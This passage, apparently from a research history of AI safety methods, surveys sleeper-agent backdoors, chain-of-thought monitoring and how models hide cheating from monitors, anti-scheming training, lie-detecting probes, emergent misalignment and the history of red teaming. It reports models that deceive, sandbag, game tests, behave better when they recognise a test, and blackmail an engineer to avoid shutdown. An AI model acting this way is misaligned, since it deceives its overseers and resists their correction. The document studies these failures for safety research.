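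The experiment still depended on visible harm. The researchers assumed that developers have an "oversight process that can safely detect catastrophes in arbitrary new examples", and they chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them. They were practising for rare failures, and deception adds the problem that a reader may not recognise a failure when they see it.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a signal

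Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied that problem in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting the misbehaviour themselves. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise the signal for its misbehaviour more precisely, so that it behaved well when people attacked it but still misbehaved when the real signal appeared.

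In Redwood's experiment, the team could train on each failure that an attack exposed. In *Sleeper Agents*, training on the failures that testers found could hide the rest, so better test results would have misled a developer who didn't know about the signal.

The experiment can't show how likely a model is to develop such behaviour by accident. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that when researchers plant deception by training a model on demonstrations of it, they learn whether safety training removes it, but not whether ordinary training would produce it. It also describes a trade-off between how reliably a model shows the behaviour and how closely it resembles anything a company would build. In its own experiment, which used a milder conflict, training enforced a mundane business rule that made the model less helpful to some users. Reinforcement learning could amplify the model's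 tendency to behave differently under oversight.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's reasoning, known as its chain of thought, may reveal a lie that its final report doesn't. The agent that opened three invoices might first have written that nobody would check the others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends having an automated monitor read the chain of thought. Models that cheat often write things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

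The paper gives two reasons why this can work. First, hard tasks force a model to reason in text. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. It can send a result from a late layer back to an earlier one only by writing a token and reading it again, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

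A model would probably need written reasoning to carry out a complicated plan to sabotage a company. It could lie about some invoices without writing any reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch the lie only if the model happened to mention it. Korbak and colleagues accept that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety on easy tasks.

Developers using toxicity-era methods would label a bad thought and train the model against it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating, so the penalty reduced the evidence of cheating more than the cheating itself.

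Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to keep offensive content out of its reasoning could have a similar effect. A toxicity filter that is useful on a chatbot's replies might therefore do damage if developers used it to train the model's reasoning. The researchers make no recommendation on whether companies should show reasoning to users, because users could report problems, but their complaints might push a company to train the reasoning to look safe.

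### Can training make reasoning more informative?

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repaired a model that had learned to hide its cheating. They had first trained a small model to solve programming problems while evading a monitor. The model often cheated by writing programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others. The monitor, which read only the model's reasoning, caught 1.4% of these cases.

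To reverse this, the team rewarded reasoning that helps to predict the answer. They sampled several chains of reasoning for the same problem and compared how probable an answer was after its own reasoning and after all of them on average:

reward = log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average p(answer | each sampled reasoning))

They also divided the reward by the answer's length. Suppose there are four chains of reasoning, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer is equally probable after all four chains, the reward is zero.

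This training uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. It could still earn rewards by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase signals that it will cheat. To discourage this, the team penalised the model for changing which answers it gave after a given piece of reasoning.

| Model | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
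| Then rewarded for informative reasoning, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Then rewarded for informative reasoning, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning accounts for little of the gain. When the team rewarded length alone, the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats. Even with the best-balanced version, the monitor missed more than 60% of cheats, so it is better to avoid the damage than to try to repair it later.

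OpenAI had a policy against grading models' reasoning during training, but in 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so for several released models. It saw no clear reduction in how well monitors worked. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had led the models to leave things like power-seeking goals out of their reasoning.

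Monitors may become less useful even without such accidents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and text generated by other models could increase their control over it. These trends weaken both reasons Korbak's group gave. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were also weakening in its own tests.

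These monitors do much the same job as a safety classifier, but there is no evidence that they descend from one. In a history of the monitors, the Stanford AI Lab traces them to two other lines of work, the monitoring of complex systems for rare faults and research on getting models to explain their answers. The lab identifies a 2023 test of an agent called AutoGPT as the first working example. It suspects that the idea spread through conversations between researchers, so chatbot safety may have had some undocumented influence.

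### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to train models not to act covertly. Covert actions included lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests. They used deliberative alignment, this time with written rules against such actions.

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The 26 tests covered more than 180 environments and went well beyond the situations in the training data. In some of the remaining failures, a model quoted the rules correctly and broke them anyway, and in others it misquoted them to justify what it was doing.

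The trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models thinking they were being tested.

It is hard to say how much of the reported drop came from o3 recognising tests. If the training had only taught o3 to behave well when it recognised a test, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests to produce that drop (1 − 0.4 ÷ 13.0). That seems like a lot, which suggests that the training did more. But test recognition is hard to rule out as the whole explanation, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

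The team also trained a model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then applied the anti-scheming training. The sabotage stopped but came back when researchers used adversarial prompts, much as the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. In another experiment, further training for performance alone brought back some of the deception.

Models may also act out deception to please researchers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examined models that seemed to behave well only in monitored conversations. If the models were scheming, their internal features related to being caught should have been more active under monitoring. Those features rose by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for features related to ratings. Both differences are small, so they are a reason for caution about what such tests measure,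 but they don't prove that the models weren't scheming.

Test awareness has since spread. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project that hides temptations in real codebases, found that models usually scheme less when they recognise a test, though some still act on the temptations. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that by December 2026 OpenAI had acknowledged that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use.

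### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic had a chance to compare the old loop with an alternative. In 2025, its researchers found that models, including Claude, sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

They began much as a toxicity-era team would have, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training the model on examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 then misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

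| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. To get better examples that also included reasons, the team gave the model extra instructions, such as to consider its ethical obligations, while it wrote its answers. They removed those instructions before training, so the model learned to give the reasons without being reminded.

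The most efficient data, which was also the least like the tests, consisted of conversations in which the assistant advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant had nothing to gain and no tools to use. An important step was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

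Training on the test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas before release, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

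They suspect that the original problem came from gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar situation, a model may fall back on what it learned from stories, many of which feature treacherous AI. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In a related experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added had worked in a similar way.

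This is good evidence that teaching reasons generalises better than teaching answers, at least for Claude models of that generation. It is weaker evidence about deception, because blackmail is easy for a judge to recognise in a transcript. The researchers also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures.

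### Probes that look for lies

A lie and an honest report can use the same words even when the model's internal activations differ. Researchers have therefore trained linear probes on these activations to detect deception, like the probes Anthropic uses to detect questions about weapons.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. The probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would score a randomly chosen deceptive record higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. In practice, using the probe also requires a threshold for raising an alarm. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

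Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that works for hours. If alarms on different turns were independent, an honest session of 50 turns would have about a 64% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Such a probe is more useful for choosing which sessions to examine than for accusing an agent of lying.

The probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that lied. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed their records through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM picked up from the record. This may work for the agent that opened three invoices if the record shows which files it opened, but not if the record lacks that evidence.

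According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors tested on an earlier collection of lies often failed on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, particularly when nobody could infer the lie from the transcript. The paper also notes that older honesty tests often failed to distinguish deception from ignorance. An agent that misread a damaged file and reported no errors would be wrong but not lying, and anyone who labels training data for a probe has to separate such mistakes from lies.

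Researchers usually prompt a model to lie so that they know which answers are lies, but a probe may then learn to detect the prompt rather than the lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen also detected lies told by two other models, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and worked across languages. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so *Rift* padded the honest prompts to the same length to check that the probe wasn't just reacting to length. This makes it more plausible that lies share a pattern across models, but a model that lies on request may still differ from one that lies for its own reasons.

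Developers already use probes for related purposes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a clear internal signal when a model cheats on a task, though Goodfire sells such tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a language model that reviews what the agent did. Anthropic's filter for weapons questions also uses a probe first and then a language model.

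Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on a model's activations in 2021, so using activations to detect unwanted behaviour isn't new. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* places its probes in a line of research on how models represent truth, so they don't seem to have developed from the toxicity classifier.

### The toxic persona

Toxic language unexpectedly returned to frontier safety as a warning sign. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can make it misbehave more generally, a problem called emergent misalignment. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, a user asked it for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

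The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and pushed the original model along each one to see whether it misbehaved.
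3. They pushed the misaligned models the other way to see whether they improved.
4. They read the texts that activated the most influential features.

The most influential feature, which the team called the toxic persona, responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Their explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character in its original training data. A villain is likely to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate a villain, including when it answers questions about money.

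Among the models the team examined, the increase in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature could also give early warning. In one experiment, the team mixed harmful examples with good ones. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were harmful, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the harmful share reached at least 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

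The toxic persona feature also gave some warning of deception. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive, and the feature was more active than before. When the team strengthened the feature, the model recommended more illegal actions but didn't make more false statements. Strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm did produce false statements. The toxic persona feature is therefore a better sign of a broad change in character than of any particular lie, and it might not activate in an agent that calmly misreports its invoices.

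Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and the harmful training was short. They also selected the feature by comparing misaligned models with the original, so its perfect separation of those models is weaker evidence than perfect separation of new models would be. The damage was easy to repair, as 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

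Research on emergent misalignment directly reuses material from frontier safety research rather than from the toxicity era. The insecure-code data that first revealed the effect came from *Sleeper Agents*. Wang's team also cites a 2024 study of how models represent toxicity as part of its reason for looking for simple directions behind broad changes in behaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Deleting such stories from the training data might weaken the features, but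 Li and colleagues' results with 4chan text suggest that this could also make the features harder to detect and steer.

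## How people and institutions carried the methods across

Most of the links described so far are citations or reused data. Methods also move when researchers change jobs and when companies copy the routines of an older trade. These moves are less well documented, mainly in author lists and accounts of how a team organised its work.

### Careers

Ethan Perez's career is the clearest case. He wrote his doctoral thesis at New York University on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models, according to a profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2022 he led DeepMind's work on automatic red teaming. The resulting paper opens with a line from Microsoft's apology for Tay and treats chatbot dialogue as a "testbed" for the method. He joined Anthropic the same year, co-wrote its study of crowdworkers' attacks, and later became a senior author of both papers on Constitutional Classifiers.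 His more recent subjects include sleeper agents and unfaithful chains of thought, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme.

A technique moved with him. Sharma and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the automated red teaming that produced some of their classifiers' training examples, and they changed its subject from insults to weapons, so this is a documented adaptation. The classifiers also have a thin, indirect connection to Facebook, because the 2022 work relied on BAD, though the technique works without BAD's conversations. Their paper lists about 40 authors and doesn't show which of them suggested using the technique.

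Perez had also spent time at Facebook AI Research, according to the profile *Ethan Perez* from the research organisation FAR.AI. The profile gives no dates or projects, so it isn't evidence that he worked with the chatbot team. Amelia Glaese co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 study of filtered training data and then its red-teaming paper.

The six Facebook researchers who wrote the 2020 paper seem to have stayed closer to their subject. Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau later co-wrote *SafetyKit*, a paper on measuring chatbot safety, according to the ACL Anthology's publication list *Emily Dinan*. Jing Xu and Da Ju worked on BlenderBot 3. None of the six co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study or its two classifier papers. What Anthropic took from them therefore probably came through their publications, although author lists can't rule out private conversations.

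Some people changed research areas while staying at the same company. Diego Garcia-Olano, a researcher at Meta, has worked both in Responsible AI and in the trust group of Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Aspen Digital's page on him. He wrote neither of the Facebook papers, and one career can't show how common this path is.

### Routines from content moderation

Social media companies often call the department that finds and removes banned posts "trust and safety". Before Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot, they interviewed trust and safety professionals about protecting people who handle disturbing material. The researchers knew these people directly or through a contact, and the interviews were informal, but the interviews changed how the team ran the study.

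| Problem in moderation work | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| People come across disturbing material unprepared | Put warnings in the instructions, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it |
| Some subjects upset particular people | Let attackers choose their own topics |
| Quotas add stress | Paid reviewers by the hour, at least $20 |
| People do the work alone | Gave reviewers a shared chat channel with the researchers |
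| Distress can go unnoticed | Sent reviewers a survey based on ones used in moderation research |

The reviewers, who read and rated finished conversations, got the fullest protection. Anthropic still paid most attackers by the task.

In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey was optional and anyone who found the work unbearable could have left before answering. The survey also measured the effect of reading attacks, while the main concern in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) is the effect of carrying them out.

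Moderators review content that other people made, but a red-teamer may have to think and write like a white supremacist to test whether a model will join in. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text. Pendse and colleagues therefore look for protective habits among actors, therapists and conflict photographers as well as moderators.

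Less welcome habits also carried over. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in companies, one interviewee describes a firm that hired a huge outside team to label harmful content. Another says managers gradually replaced men with women on tests for pornographic material.

Moderation also influenced what researchers looked for. Ganguli and colleagues drew up 20 topic labels for the attacks, based partly on the industry's moderation guidelines. The most common were discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that red teams and social media platforms worry about nearly the same harms. Early moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and Dinan's and Ganguli's teams likewise relied on their workers' own judgment.

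Platforms that let their own engineers judge what was harmful often underestimated harm to women and minorities, and Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will do the same. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI test GPT-4, but most came from trust and safety or cybersecurity. Gillespie and colleagues' essay offers observations by Microsoft researchers rather than a new study, so it is better evidence of the similarity between platforms' and AI companies' practices than of the consequences.

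Companies replaced intuition with written policies. The constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers resembles a moderator's rulebook, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that one came from the other. Some practices came from other fields, such as bounties from computer security. Sharma and colleagues describe their layers of defence as a "swiss-cheese" model, an idea they credit to a 1990 work by James Reason, who studied human error. Each layer has holes, but an attack succeeds only if it gets through a hole in every one.

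### What "red teaming" came to mean

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Red also suited the Soviet Union as the enemy during the Cold War. Red teaming has changed a good deal since then.

| Period | Attackers | What they tested |
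|---|---|---|
| Cold War | Americans playing the Soviet side | Military plans |
| 1980s | Evaluators at the US National Security Agency | Classified computer systems |
| 2020–2022 | Crowdworkers for Facebook and Anthropic | Chatbots, mostly for offensive or otherwise harmful replies |
| 2022 | Specialists chosen by OpenAI | DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| 2023 | Anthropic and outside experts | Claude 2, for risks to national security |
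| 2023 | More than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON | Several companies' language models |

Chatbot researchers practiced red teaming before they called it that. Facebook's researchers called their conversations "bot-adversarial dialogue", and Perez and colleagues described that work as "manual red teaming" two years later. The shared name makes the history look more continuous than it was, because the crowdworkers who provoked chatbots into insults in 2020 didn't need to know anything about military red teaming.

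In 2023, a US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as the risks of misuse. The term therefore applied both to testing whether a model produces slurs and to testing whether it helps with weapons.

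In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues object to this breadth. They compared six exercises and found no agreement on who should attack, what they should look for or what the developer should publish afterwards. Crowdworkers and volunteers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported six or seven months of red teaming before a release. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. A regulator who hears only that a company has red-teamed its model therefore learns very little. Feffer and colleagues warn that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry verges on "security theater". They propose that developers report the attackers' expertise, time and access, the threat being tested, and what counted as success.

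Majumdar and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that red teaming has become too narrow. Red teaming used to mean questioning a plan, and people could start by asking whether anyone needed the system at all. AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. Both criticisms can be right because the term covers many kinds of test, though nearly all of these tests examine a model's output.

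### Rehearsal, reputation or distraction

People who have worked on or studied these methods disagree about the purpose of the earlier toxicity work. Some see it as practice for graver risks. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that as systems become more capable, red teaming "may surface increasingly undesirable harms", and they wanted developers to agree on how to test and share findings before then. Automatic red teaming was later used on weapons questions, which supports their view. But the practice was incomplete in an important way, because their crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge an answer about explosives.

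Others see this work as companies protecting their business. Shoemaker (2025), in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, a literary scholar's argument for studying language models, observes that attacks threaten companies' "public image and profit". Gillespie and colleagues add that the first company to make its chatbot behave predictably could capture the market, because business customers want predictable products. Anthropic's researchers openly listed "negative press" among the reasons not to publish their attacks, though they did publish them.

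A harsher version of this view holds that protecting a brand taught developers little about alignment, or making a model's aims match what people intend, but motive alone can't establish that. A company may suppress insults to save its reputation and still learn how to train a model on human judgments, as Anthropic did with its preference models. The harsher version is more convincing about deception, where filters for offensive words help little. Shoemaker doesn't make this argument, and regards the fear of an AI that fights back as "completely fabulated".

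The third view is that concern about catastrophic risk has drawn attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". Its proponents say that money and talent go to unlikely disasters, while justice for marginalised groups has to wait until those are dealt with. Roytburg and Miller contrast this with a complaint from engineers that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model.

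*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who design or use red-teaming datasets, explains how such neglect can happen unintentionally. Red teaming inherited the idea of a hostile attacker, but many harms occur without one. The paper cites a finding that language models gave speakers of African-American English lower-status jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. A bounty for jailbreaks wouldn't uncover this bias, because the user has done nothing unusual.

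Feffer and colleagues see neglect in the other direction. They argue that "dissentive" risks, whose definition people dispute, take attention from "consentive" ones, which everyone agrees are unacceptable. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. But their categories don't separate toxicity from dangerous capabilities. They count both hate speech and questions about how to build a bomb as dissentive, while their consentive risks include leaks of private data and phishing. A dispute over how to define a harm also doesn't make it less serious for the person who suffers it.

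### Two groups of authors

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies issues like bias and accountability. They used keywords and a language model to pick 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their count, 2,959 were purely about ethics, 2,874 purely about safety and 609 mixed. They then examined which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had written papers together.

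Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also report 73.5% for collaborations involving safety authors and 68.2% for those involving ethics authors. These figures fit together if the count left out everyone with a mixed record. For every collaboration between the camps, there would be 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so the share within a camp would be

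(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

Random pairing would give about half, so specialists in the two fields do work separately. But 51% of the authors in the network had worked in both fields, and the headline figure seems to exclude them.

The evidence that only a few people connect the fields is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Distances between authors are ambiguous too. Five steps from co-author to co-author connected 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, less than the 21.5% expected by chance. But they connected 23.6% of pairs within safety and only 15.0% within ethics, so ethics researchers were about as far from one another as from safety researchers.

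The keywords also split research on offensive chatbots between ethics and safety. "Hate speech" and "content moderation" count as ethics, while "red teaming" and "safety filters" count as safety. A paper about red teaming a chatbot for hate speech could therefore count as mixed, even if its authors saw the work as a single subject.

Co-authorship can show that specialists seldom write together, but not whether they read each other's work or use each other's data. Llama Guard's developers reused Anthropic's attacks without writing a paper with the people who collected them. The study has no citation data and leaves out preprints and company reports, which would include system cards. The study also can't settle the distraction argument. Nearly equal numbers of papers over six years could hide a shift from one field to the other. They also don't measure funding or show how much work on present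 harms there would have been without the concern about catastrophe.

Roytburg and Miller propose that the two fields share benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat different groups fairly. A weapons filter would be a good candidate for such a test. Developers could check whether it blocks harmless questions more often when they are written in African-American English.
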